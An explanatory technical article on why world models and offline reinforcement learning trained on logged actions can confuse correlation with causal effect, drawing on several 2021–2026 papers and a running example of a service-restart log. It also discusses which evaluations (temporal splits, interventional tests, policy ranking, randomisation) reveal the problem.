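*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) adds a requirement called consistency, which means that the recorded outcome must be the one the named action produces. If the shop's engineers wrote "restart" for a procedure that also cleared the request queue, their records wouldn't show the outcome of the agent's plain restart.

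Yu shows with two small examples that either condition can fail while the other holds. In one, the behaviour policy always takes action 0, and the outcome is always 0. The only thing hidden is the result of action 1, which could be 0 or 1 without changing the log.

In the other example, a demonstrator sees a coin toss that the log leaves out and picks action 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The outcome is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. The action may determine the outcome, or the coin may determine it and the action have no effect. Setting the action to 1 would give an outcome of 1 every time in the first case, but only half the time in the second. Coverage is perfect, since the demonstrator takes each action half the time, but we can't tell from the log which case is true.

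Yu also calculates how much reward a decision-maker can lose through such ignorance. Suppose the usual action always yields a reward of 0.5, while an untried one either always yields 1 or always yields 0. Any rule that chooses between them using only the log will average at least 0.25 less than the best choice in at least one of the two cases. Trying the other action once would reveal which case it is.

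An engineer can roughly check coverage by counting how often each action occurs in similar situations. They can't check for unseen confounders in the same way, because the log doesn't record them. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible.

### World models and imitated world-action models

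A system can predict the future without comparing actions at all. Yu studies one type of world-action model, trained by imitation, which works in two steps. It predicts a future from the history alone, then infers which action went with that future in the log. Averaged over the predicted futures, this gives back the behaviour policy:

Σ p(o′ | h) · p(a | h, o′) = p(a | h), summed over o′

If the system is trained perfectly and samples its predicted futures in proportion to their probability, it chooses actions with the same probabilities as a policy that imitates the log directly. Yu stresses that predicting the future may still have practical benefits, such as using large collections of video.

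In the shop, such a system would restart the service half the time, as the engineers did. But it has no information about which faults are severe, so it would restart equally often for both kinds, and the service would recover in only 60% of cases, compared with 63% for the engineers. If the system always started from the assumption that the service recovers and inferred the action from that, the recovery rate would drop to about 59%. Of the 630 recoveries in the table, 290 followed a restart, so the system would restart only 46% of the time.

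Yu shows that a well-trained world-action model also contains enough information to compare actions, as a world model does. This requires fixing the action and calculating p(o′|h,a) from the model's two parts. The result is still the observational prediction, so in the shop it would again give 58% and 68%. To choose better actions than the people who produced the log, a planner needs a model that also gets the causal effects right.

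### When the model has less information than the policy

If the shop's agent waits after every fault without knowing the severity, half of its cases will be severe, and its new records will show the true recovery rate of 50%. But data that an agent collects itself can be misleading if the agent chose its actions using information that the model lacks.

Predicting every future camera image is slow, so many world models predict only the reward for a given sequence of actions. Rezende and colleagues call a model that leaves out some of the observations a partial model, and they show how it can fail. If the policy used the omitted observations to choose its actions, those observations are confounders, even though the agent recorded them.

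In the paper's example, an agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1 point, hugging the grizzly loses half a point, and running away earns nothing. The agent can see which bear it has met, but the partial model receives only the starting state and the planned actions.

Suppose the agent usually acts sensibly, hugging 90% of the teddy bears and 10% of the grizzlies. Then 90% of the hugs in its records involve a teddy bear, and the model predicts a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 for "visit the forest, then hug". The true average for hugging whichever bear turns up is 0.25. If the agent can also stay at home for 0.6 points, home is the best choice, because even perfect behaviour in the forest earns only 0.5 on average. But a planner that uses the model will choose the forest, because the predicted 0.85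 is higher than 0.6.

Rezende and colleagues tested a partial model trained on data from an agent that acted correctly in 90% of its bear encounters. A skilled agent rarely hugs a grizzly, so hugging looks safe in its records. A policy trained inside the model earned a reward of less than 0.6, while the model predicted more than 0.6. In a separate analysis of 500 random behaviour policies, the partial model overestimated reward by more as the behaviour policy improved.

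Their solution, the *causally correct partial model*, adds a small piece of information that carries the observations' influence on the action. This can be the action the agent intended before it occasionally substituted a random one to explore. The model learns how often the agent intends to hug, and what happens when it then hugs or runs. In a rollout, the model predicts the intention first, and the planner then chooses the action. This works only if every action sometimes follows every intention, which is the coverage condition again. With this change, the policy trained inside the model earned the full 0.6, and the model predicted that value correctly.

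The correction also helped in larger environments. In a simplified Pac-Man game, planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly less than planning with the corrected one. In a 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the corrected model's rollouts correctly ended with food about half the time, while the uncorrected model's did so too often. MuZero, which also plans without predicting observations, did surprisingly well in such tests. Rezende and colleagues attribute this partly to its estimate of the value of the first action, which is free of this bias and steers the search away from bad branches.

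The same problem could arise in the shop if the agent reads the whole log file but its world model, to save computing time, receives only the error rate.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Some models predict both actions and observations as one long sequence. Language models are the best-known example. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error called self-delusion that can occur when such a model also chooses the actions.

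In a simple example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without being told where the prize was, correctly predicts that the expert will find it. If the model picks a box itself, it can only guess, so the true probability of a prize is one half. But it still predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own guess as if it were the expert's informed choice.

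Let θ be the hidden fact, such as the location of the prize. After an action a and an observation o, the mistaken and the correct beliefs about θ are:

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a)

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a)

The mistaken version includes p(a|θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken this action. The action is evidence about θ if an expert chose it, but not if the model did.

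Over several steps, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that starts with no preference tries arm 3 and wins nothing. Under the mistaken formula, its belief that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, because it treats its own choice as evidence that outweighs the loss; under the correct formula, the belief falls to about 8%. With the mistaken formula, the model settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. In all three runs with the correct formula, it mostly chose the best arm by the end.

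A world model that uses the history can make this mistake even if it never chooses an action, because the history includes the agent's earlier actions. Suppose engineers restarted a service three times in a row only when they knew a fault was severe. If an agent that doesn't know the severity restarts the service three times, the model will predict as if the fault were severe.

Applying the correct formula requires knowing the causal structure, including whether the prize was in its box before the choice. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts and an expert shows what the right action would have been. They wrote that learning to act correctly from recorded demonstrations alone was still an open problem.

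*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that is asked who wrote a research paper. The model guesses "Maxwell" and then treats the name in its own answer as evidence that Maxwell is the author. A larger model trained on more of the same data would still have this problem. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions removes the problem in the limit, because those actions don't depend on information the model lacks.

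They also describe a related error, in which a model judges an action by results that depend on later actions. In a three-round card game, playing a diamond in every round guarantees a win, while opening with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. In records of random play, only a quarter of the games that open with a diamond end in a win, because most players don't play diamonds in both remaining rounds. A model that picks the opening most common among winners therefore opens with a heart, even if it could play the remaining rounds perfectly. Similarly, a record of the payment service an hour after a restart reflects both the restart and whatever the engineers did during that hour.

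### When the problem is absent

If the model receives everything that influenced the choice of action, the observational and interventional predictions are the same wherever the data cover the action being predicted. Ortega and colleagues add that the difference can be negligible when the observations reveal nearly all the hidden information. In a deterministic environment, even a partial model is correct if it has the full starting state, because that state and the actions determine the result.

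A simulator that records its complete state at every step meets the first condition by design. The language model that predicted ALFWorld's household tasks almost perfectly came close, since it received a full description of the starting state. MLE-World is also well placed for most of its predictions, because once the code is fixed, the program's output doesn't depend on why a language model wrote it.

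Even in a simulator, what followed an action can differ from what it caused. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that the agents that collect the data may have sensors that the learner lacks. If a simulated robot arm chooses its movements using the exact position of every object, and the world model receives only camera images, the movements can reveal where a hidden object is. The model will learn that reaching behind a box usually ends with the arm holding something, because the arm reached there only when it had the object's position.

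## What does a good score on later data show, and which tests show more?

A good score on later data shows that a model predicts well as long as people keep choosing actions the way they did before. It doesn't show that the model gets the effects of those actions right. The most direct way to check the effects is to take different actions in the same situation and compare the results with the model's predictions.

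### What a temporal split catches

In a temporal split, an engineer trains the model on earlier records and tests it on later ones. Splitting the records at random tends to make the model look better than it is. For example, the shop's records for 14:05 and 14:15 describe the same outage. If the first is used for training and the second for testing, a model that has memorised the outage can score well without having learned anything general about restarts. A random split also lets a model learn from June's records how a new release behaves and use that to predict what happened in May.

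Later data also reveal drift, which is a change in the environment itself. If a new release makes the service slower to start, the predictions get worse, and the test score drops.

In *ACTTIME*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used temporal splits for two of their four simulated systems. For a building's battery, they trained on the first 70% of the timeline, tuned on the next 15% and tested on the last 15%. For a greenhouse, they trained on weather from 2008 to 2010, tuned on 2011 and tested on 2012. They calculated the averages for scaling the data from the training records alone, so the scaling used no information from the test period.

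A temporal split doesn't remove a leak that is in both the earlier and later records. For example, if engineers fill in a "cause of fault" field after the service has recovered, the field hints at the outcome in both sets of records, but the agent won't have that hint when it needs a prediction.

### What a temporal split misses

In the restart example, the log shows recovery after 58% of restarts and 68% of waits, because the engineers restarted mostly the severe faults. If every fault were restarted, 70% would recover, compared with 50% if none were. If the engineers keep choosing which faults to restart in the same way, next month's records will again show about 58% and 68%. A model that predicts those figures will then get the best score possible for a model with the same information, and a model that predicts 70% and 50% will score worse.

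The result changes if the owner introduces a new rule under which the engineers toss a coin at every fault and restart on heads. Severe and minor faults are then equally common among restarts and waits, and the records show 70% and 50%. These are the average losses of the two models in each case (lower is better):

| Later records | Confounded model (predicts 58% and 68%) | Causally correct model (predicts 70% and 50%) |
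|---|---|---|
| Engineers keep their habits | 0.654 | 0.703 |
| Engineers toss a coin | 0.702 | 0.652 |

A temporal split can therefore expose this confounding only if the behaviour policy changes between the training period and the test period. Even then, an analyst may mistake the jump in error for drift. The engineers restart half of all faults under both policies, so the share of restarts does not reveal the change, and a better release could equally explain the higher recovery rate after restarts. To tell the two explanations apart, the analyst has to know that a coin flip decided the restarts in the test period.

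Analysts usually respond to drift by retraining on recent data. That would work here if the analyst used only records from the coin-tossing period. With an equal mix of old and new records, the model would predict 64% after a restart and 59% after waiting, which understates the benefit of a restart by three quarters.

Retraining can also make the model worse. If the engineers instead begin restarting 90% of severe faults and 10% of minor ones, the later records will show success rates of 54% after a restart and 74% after waiting. The old model's average loss falls from 0.654 to 0.637 on these records, so the test does not reveal the problem. A model retrained on them would predict a 20-percentage-point advantage for waiting, up from 10 before.

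### Accurate predictions that do harm

Putting a model into use changes the policy, and the model's predictions can then look better even when using it does harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They study medical models that predict an outcome from a patient's characteristics, without the treatment as an input.

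Their example is a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. A model trained on past patients uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who wouldn't.

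Some invented figures show what happens to the model's score. Half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. Overall survival was 50% when the hospital treated everyone and is 40% under the new policy.

A common score for such models is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen survivor higher than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has grown.

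van Amsterdam and colleagues derive the conditions for a simple setting. There are two groups of patients, and the old policy treated either everyone or no one. The new policy treats only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The AUC will then stay the same or rise if treatment doesn't lower the probability of that outcome in either group. The new policy does harm if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefited, or extends treatment to a group that it hurts. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past data.

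As a result, the same change in AUC can mean opposite things:

| Predicted outcome and new policy | Old policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Bad outcome, treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Good outcome, treat patients with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Good outcome, treat patients with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

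Calibration is a different check, which a model passes if, for example, the outcome occurs in 40% of the cases to which it gives a 40% chance. In the invented example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients survive after the change, so it fails. But it would also fail if the new policy saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if the new policy changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment has no effect. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for deciding on treatment.

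A hospital could also compare survival before and after the change, but other policies may have changed in the same period. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. Their proofs don't cover hospitals whose old policy already varied from patient to patient, which is more common.

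### Eight levels of evidence

Yu and colleagues sort the tests in the literature on world models into eight levels, from the look of the output to the quality of the decisions:

| Level | What the test checks |
|---|---|
| L0: visual plausibility | The output looks like a real image or video |
| L1: logged-future prediction | The prediction matches records held back from training |
| L2: semantic alignment | The prediction fits the instruction, the task and the scene |
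| L3: physical plausibility | Objects obey physical and geometric constraints |
| L4: interventional fidelity | A different action leads to the right difference in the result |
| L5: outcome fidelity | Predicted success, reward or progress is correct |
| L6: policy ranking | Policies compare in the model as they do in reality |
| L7: planning and optimisation | Decisions improve when an agent uses the model |

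A temporal split is an L1 test. Yu and colleagues consider L4 a strong candidate for the minimum requirement for a model meant to guide decisions. They warn against treating the levels as a single scale. A model that predicts abstract features has no images to grade at L0 but may still do well at L7.

Yu and colleagues object to relying on the lower levels mainly because high scores there often fail to carry over to the higher ones. Researchers in reinforcement learning established years ago that how accurately a model predicts one step ahead is often a poor guide to how well an agent performs with it, a problem known as objective mismatch. Yu and colleagues find the same problem in two recent robotics benchmarks. WorldArena compares 16 measures of video quality with measures of usefulness, and the two produce different rankings of world models. RoboWM-Bench tests whether a robot can carry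 out what a generated video shows, and video quality doesn't reliably predict whether it can.

### Several actions from one state

The direct test at L4 is to return the environment to one state several times, take a different action each time, and compare each result with the prediction. Yu and colleagues define the interventional prediction error as an average over a set of histories and action sequences:

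IPE = average of distance( Φ(predicted trajectory), Φ(actual trajectory after do(a)) )

The function Φ picks out what matters for the task, such as the positions of objects or whether customers can pay. A second measure compares two actions from the same history and checks whether the model correctly predicts the difference between their results.

An engineer at the shop could copy the whole service at the moment of a fault, restart one copy and leave the other alone. The fault is equally severe in both copies, so severity can't distort the comparison. Over a representative sample of faults, restarting would do 20 points better than waiting, while the confounded model predicts that it will do 10 points worse. But the copy must include everything that affects recovery. If the cause is a broken database on another machine, both copies may behave differently from the original.

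This test is easy to run in a simulator but much harder with physical robots. Yu and colleagues suggest resetting objects on a table by hand, rebuilding a real scene in a simulator, or comparing similar stretches of past recordings, but only actions that a robot actually took support a strong claim. For models trained on videos of people, a separate program has to infer the actions, so the test measures that program and the world model together.

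### Zhou and colleagues' test in four simulators

Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of test on eight methods, including their own, ActTime. The four simulated systems were a building's battery, traffic lights at a junction, a greenhouse and a supply chain. Each training history came with a single sequence of actions and its result. For testing, Zhou and colleagues returned the simulator to one state and ran between 6 and 64 action plans from it, depending on the system and the test, with the same weather, demand or traffic each time. They measured four things:

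- **Prediction error** is the error on the actions that the controller really took.
- **Effect error** is the error in the predicted difference between an alternative plan and a reference plan, divided by the size of the true difference. A model that ignores the action scores exactly 1.
- **Regret** measures how much worse the plan chosen with the model is than the best plan on offer. It is 0 for a perfect choice and 1 for a choice no better than random.
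- **Closed-loop cost** is the cost when a planner controls the simulator with the model, replanning after every step.

These are the results for three of the methods on the building's battery, where lower is better throughout. TFT is a forecasting network, and RSSM is a latent dynamics model:

| Method | Prediction error | Effect error | Regret | Closed-loop cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActTime | **0.249** | 0.073 | **0.280** | 0.832 |
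| TFT | 0.258 | **0.050** | 0.288 | 0.825 |
| RSSM | 0.250 | 0.079 | 0.374 | **0.820** |

Each of the three is the best of all eight methods on at least one measure. The measures are related, since ActTime came first in 12 of the 16 combinations of system and measure. But when Zhou and colleagues compared the methods two at a time, the order reversed between prediction error and effect error for 17.8% of pairs on average. It reversed between effect error and the ranking of plans for 28.4% of pairs on average, and for 41.3% on the building's battery. If the measures were unrelated, about half of the pairs would reverse.

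For each test history, Zhou and colleagues also took the method with the lowest prediction error and compared its effect error with the lowest achieved by any method. The selected method's effect error was on average 51.8% higher for the battery but only 5.1% higher for the greenhouse. The tests on both systems used temporal splits, so a good score on later data was a useful guide to the effects of actions for the greenhouse but a poor one for the battery.

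In the traffic simulation, four of the simpler methods received the planned actions as input and still had effect errors between 0.91 and 1.09, about as bad as assuming the lights make no difference. A version of ActTime without the actions predicted the recorded traffic better than any of these four. In the supply chain, a simple linear regression had almost three times ActTime's prediction error, yet it had the lowest regret of all the methods.

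Hidden confounders did not cause these reversals, and Zhou and colleagues say they did not test for them. They generated the training data with partly random controllers and added short runs with assigned plans to cover more actions. The reversals show that even in these favourable conditions, ordinary errors in a fitted model can keep better predictions from leading to better decisions. An operations log could add confounding to these errors.

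### Policies inside the model

A test at L6 runs complete policies. An open-loop test always starts the model from real observations, whereas in a closed-loop test the policy acts within a rollout and responds to the model's predictions. Errors can then lead the policy into situations that the log never contained. According to Yu and colleagues, many models do well in open-loop tests but much worse in closed-loop ones.

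Researchers then compare each policy's success rate in the model with its rate in reality. They use several measures of agreement:

- Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of success rates follow a straight line.
- Spearman correlation compares only the order.
- Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of policies that the model puts in the right order.
- Mean maximum rank violation takes, for each policy, the largest number of places by which the model ranks it below a policy that is really worse, and averages these numbers.

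In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a model that generates video from a robot's actions, and had GPT-4o judge from selected frames whether the robot had completed its task. They tested the OpenVLA policy in this world model and in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator. The world model's training data included some of OpenVLA's runs. On four sets of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 91%, 72%, 56% and 47% of attempts in LIBERO, and in 69%, 56%, 28% and 16% in the world model. The world model put the task sets in the right order but underestimated the success rates.

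Quevedo and colleagues then added random noise to OpenVLA's actions, which produced three worse policies:

| Noise level | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The order is right again, and the Pearson correlation across these three rows is 0.96. But the model made a policy that nearly always fails look like one that works half the time. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the model tends to predict successes that would not happen when the actions are unlike those in its training data.

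They also conclude that the model preserves the ranking of policies, but it does so only among the noisy policies. The original OpenVLA averaged about 67% in LIBERO and 42% in the world model, where it scored below the version with noise level 0.1. The margins of error are wide enough that this reversal could be chance, but the model still failed to separate a policy that succeeds in two thirds of attempts from one that succeeds in a tenth. Including the original policy lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.96 to about 0.47.

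WorldGym, a later version of this work, compares success in the model with success on real robots. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reruns its test with five world models, three robot policies and 17 tasks. Each policy runs three times from each of ten starting frames per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 judges the result from three frames of the generated video. The paper correlates success rates in the world model with real success rates, both across the 17 tasks for each policy and across all 51 policy-task pairs.

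The 51 combinations make the test look larger than it is, because they involve only three policies. A correlation across one policy's tasks shows how well the model separates easy tasks from hard ones. That separation may also make the pooled correlation high, even if the model doesn't rank the policies correctly. Three policies can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking would be right one time in six.

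The Gemini Robotics team ran a related test in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using a simulator based on the video generator Veo. Yu and colleagues list it as an L6 study that uses Pearson correlation and rank violation. The study also covers unfamiliar conditions and a search for unsafe behaviour, and its safety findings are qualitative.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes a much larger comparison of seven world models on eight tasks, with more than 324,000 rollouts. How well a model agreed with reality depended partly on its training data, its memory and how it represented actions. The model built on these findings beat strong baselines by 14.9% on the study's main measure of agreement.

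### What a high rank correlation leaves untested

A ranking of policies doesn't give their success rates. A correct ranking is enough if the shop's owner has to choose one of three policies, but if the owner can also keep the engineers in charge, it doesn't show whether even the best policy is good enough, as the noisy versions of OpenVLA demonstrate.

A ranking also covers only the policies in the test. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, points out that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may wrongly score a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulator.

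In the shop, comparing "always restart" with "always wait" would expose the confounded model, because the model ranks them in the wrong order. But if all the policies in the test responded to a random half of the faults with a restart and differed only in how soon they called an engineer, the model could rank them perfectly and still be wrong about restarts. A policy's success rate averages over many actions, so it provides little evidence about any single action or about rare disasters. When safety matters, Yu and colleagues recommend testing the worst cases separately.

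The hardest policies to judge are those that an algorithm has optimised against the model, since the search favours actions whose value the model overestimates. Yu and colleagues measure this with the *exploitability gap*:

XGap = value of the optimised policy in the model − value of the same policy in reality

For the shop, the optimised policy is to wait after every fault, and the gap is 68% − 50%, or 18 points. Yu and colleagues recommend also reporting the real improvement over a baseline. With the engineers' own decisions as the baseline, the improvement is −13 points.

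They also recommend testing whether a model's uncertainty is a reliable sign of error. One way is to drop the most uncertain predictions and see whether the error on the rest falls. The test has to use actions chosen for the purpose, because the confounded model is perfectly calibrated on ordinary records from the shop. It predicts recovery after 58% of restarts, which matches the rate in those records.

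### What researchers rarely measure

Yu and colleagues examined about forty works that build world models for training, testing or guiding robots and other agents. The most common evidence was prediction of held-out recordings (L1) and the success of the final policy (L7), and many works reported nothing else about the world model. Policy success is the most direct evidence of usefulness, but it also depends on the reward model, the planner and the training data, so it doesn't show how much the world model contributed. About a dozen works measured agreement in ranking policies, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap. These counts come from the measures listed in the tables by Yu and colleagues, who say they did not audit every appendix.

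They propose that a benchmark include four groups of policies: those that produced the training data, fixed policies of different strengths, policies that behave differently from the data, and policies optimised inside the model. If a benchmark needs a single score, they suggest setting it to zero for any model that fails on the effects of actions, on outcomes or on ranking, so that good-looking video can't make up for the failure. For tabletop tasks, they give illustrative thresholds of 70% accuracy in ordering the effects of actions, a calibration error of at most 0.15, and 75% pairwise ranking accuracy.

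The full set of tests is often impractical on real robots, so Yu and colleagues also describe a minimum. Researchers would try several actions from the same starting position on a handful of tasks, compare three to five policies of clearly different strength, and carry out the plans that the model rates highest to see whether they work. Yu and colleagues concede that this is much weaker than a systematic search for plans that the model wrongly rates highly, but the real-robot papers in their survey almost never include tests of several actions from the same start or of the top-rated plans.

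## Do records of real interventions count as experiments?

Only some records of real interventions count as experiments. The restarts in the shop's log were real, but an engineer usually had a reason for each one, and that reason may also have affected the outcome. In an experiment, the choice of action is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, except facts the model also receives. Whether a log meets this standard depends on who chose the actions and what they could see.

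### Five kinds of log

| Who chose the action | Does hidden confounding remain? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw with known probabilities | No | The draw has no connection with the fault |
| An agent whose whole input is in the log | No, if the world model receives the same input | The input and the agent's own random choices account for every action |
| An agent that people can override | Yes | People step in when they notice something the agent missed |
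| People with side information | Yes | They respond to facts that the log leaves out |
| People in a video, with actions inferred afterwards | Yes, and the action labels may also be wrong | The people had side information, and the labels depend on what happened next |

The random draw can favor one action over another. For example, a script could restart the service 80% of the time when memory use is high and 20% of the time otherwise. An analyst can then compare cases with the same memory use, or weight each record by one divided by the probability of its action. Waiting when memory use is high has a 20% chance, so each record of it would count five times.

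An agent's whole input includes its instructions, its memory and everything its tools returned. If the log contains only a summary of this input, the omitted parts can act as confounders, as they did in the partial models of Rezende and colleagues.

Overrides can bias even a randomised log. Suppose the shop's agent tosses a coin at every fault to decide whether to restart the service or wait, while an engineer who can judge severity watches. She restarts the service in half of the severe faults where the agent chose to wait. In the log, the service then recovers after 66% of restarts and 60% of waits, so restarting appears to have a 6-point advantage instead of its true 20. Deleting the overridden cases corrects the figure for restarts to 70%, but the figure for waits stays too high, at 60%, because the engineer has taken many severe faults out of that group.

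If the log also stores what the agent proposed, an analyst can compare the proposals. The service recovers in 70% of cases after a proposed restart and in 57.5% after a proposed wait. This comparison is fair, but it measures the effect of the agent's proposal while an engineer is on watch. That effect is smaller than the effect of a restart itself.

Inferring actions from video adds another source of error. A program compares earlier and later frames and picks the action that best explains the difference. If somebody pulls at a stuck drawer and it doesn't move, the program may record that nobody pulled. A world model trained on such labels could learn that pulling always opens a drawer.

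### Observation-equivalence

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give a general condition under which logged actions are as good as interventions. The behaviour policy that produced the data and the policy that an algorithm learns from it should be *observation-equivalent*, meaning that both choose actions based on the same observations, even if they choose different actions.

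If the policies share their observations, and the history h includes them, then h contains everything that caused the logged action a. The observational and interventional predictions are then the same:

p(o′ | h, a) = p(o′ | h, do(a))

Schulte and Poupart list three situations that guarantee observation-equivalence. In online learning, the agent learns from its own actions. In on-policy learning, the behaviour policy and the learned policy are the same. Under complete observability, nothing relevant is hidden from anyone. AlphaGo's first training phase, which used games between human masters, is an example of complete observability because the players and the learner can both see the whole state of a Go board.

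They illustrate the opposite case with a hockey coach who studies match records. A player near the goal shoots only if healthy, and scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is injured. Each of them is healthy half the time. In the records, half of the shots from near the goal go in. If the coach ordered every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter would go in, because half of the players would be injured. If the records included the players' health, the scoring rate for healthy players would be one half both in the records and under the coach's order.

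The same error affects estimates for whole policies. Suppose the coach wants to know how often the team would score if players near the goal shot half the time, regardless of health. When a player passes instead, the team keeps its position half the time and gets another chance. Calculating from the recorded frequencies gives one third, but the correct answer is one sixth.

One limit of the condition is that the case for online learning assumes the learner has access to the causes of the agent's actions. A separate world model may lack that access, as the partial models did.

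On-policy data answer the narrower question of what will happen if the current policy continues. The shop's log correctly shows that the engineers will fix 63% of faults if they carry on as before, but it doesn't show how many they would fix by always restarting.

Coarse timestamps cause a different problem. If a driving log records braking and the car's own brake light at the same instant, a learner may treat the light as part of the situation before braking rather than a result of it. Schulte and Poupart also show that observation-equivalence isn't enough for counterfactuals that take the actual outcome into account, such as whether a player who shot and missed would have done better to pass.

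### Replacing an expert's records with the agent's own

An agent trained on the records of an expert who had extra information can later collect its own records, in which all the inputs to its choices are known. Douglas and colleagues, whose proof about retraining appeared above, also tested this with a padlock game. The player opened a lock by setting 15 switches, one per turn. Ten switches had the same correct position in every game, and the other five varied. The experts in the training games knew the full code, but the log did not include it.

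A small predictive model trained on these games predicted that its own guesses would open the lock, as the experts' moves had. The gap between its predicted probability of success and the true probability, measured by KL divergence, was 1.39. Douglas and colleagues then had the model play, labelled its failed attempts as failures, and trained it further on its own games. The gap fell to 0.18.

The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Records of its own games corrected its predictions but couldn't supply the missing part of the code. A model trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05% of games, so the experts' games were still very useful for learning the ten fixed switches.

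A second test examined a related error, judging an action by the poor moves that usually followed it. A model trained on every possible game of tic-tac-toe, and asked to play like a winner, averaged 0.71 points when it moved first against a random opponent. A draw counted as half a point. After two rounds of training on its own games, the model averaged 0.83. The measured inconsistency between its predictions and its play didn't fall steadily, but the proof guarantees a steady fall only in the limit.

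### Coverage

Even without hidden confounders, a log needs coverage, meaning examples of each action in the situations being compared. If a script always restarts the service when the error rate passes a threshold, the log has no example of waiting when the rate is that high, and running the script for another year won't add one.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, show how badly this can affect a world model. Let π(s) be the action that an expert always takes in state s, and T(s,a) the true next state. Now consider a model that ignores the action it is given and assumes the expert's:

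T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

This model makes no errors on the expert's records, because a always equals π(s) in them. But it predicts the same result for every action, so it is useless for comparing actions. Neither training on the expert's records nor testing on more of them can rule it out.

To see what happens in practice, Nam and colleagues trained world models on four simulated tasks and tested them on eight variants. The physics stayed the same. Each position and each action, taken separately, was within the range of the training data, but many of their combinations were rare there. In the training task Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In the variant Avoid-T, it has to reach a corner without touching the block, and in Stack-T it places the block across the target, turned the other way. These are the success rates when a planner used each model to choose actions:

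| World model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
| Predictor with exact positions | 92.7% | 100% | 70.7% |

The first three models work from images. LeWorldModel learns its own image features, while DINO-WM uses features from a pretrained network. The Sensorimotor World Model is also trained to predict the action that came between two consecutive states, which encourages it to keep information about the effects of actions. This may explain why it still performed well on Avoid-T, although it had the worst result of all on Stack-T.

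Nam and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to ignore the action. They took states from the training data, replaced the recorded action with each of nine alternatives, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less in states where the expert nearly always acted the same way, such as when approaching the block in Push-T. The model therefore seems to rely partly on the expert's habits, but it doesn't ignore the action completely. Nam and colleagues caution that a prediction that changes little isn't necessarily wrong.

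The predictor with exact positions learned from the same expert and succeeded every time on Avoid-T, so missing combinations of positions and actions can't fully explain the image models' failures there. Those models probably also misread unfamiliar scenes. On Stack-T, where the agent has to push the block in a new way, the predictor with exact positions also did worse, and its one-step error was 476 times as large as on Push-T.

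A log doesn't need to cover every combination of facts if each part of the outcome depends on only a few of them. For example, if recovery after a restart depends on free memory but not on queue length, the log needs restarts at different memory levels, whatever the queue length. Nam and colleagues prove a version of this, but they assume the model has already learned the right dependencies, which an expert's records alone may not reveal.

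### What randomising buys

Random assignment deals with both problems, since it breaks the link between hidden facts and the action and guarantees examples of every action on the list. In the restart example, the true recovery rates are 70% after restarting and 50% after waiting. The number of randomised cases needed for each action is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.7 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

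The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. Comparing two actions takes about 180 cases. If the shop randomises 5% of its decisions, it will collect them after about 3,600 faults, or roughly a year at ten faults a day.

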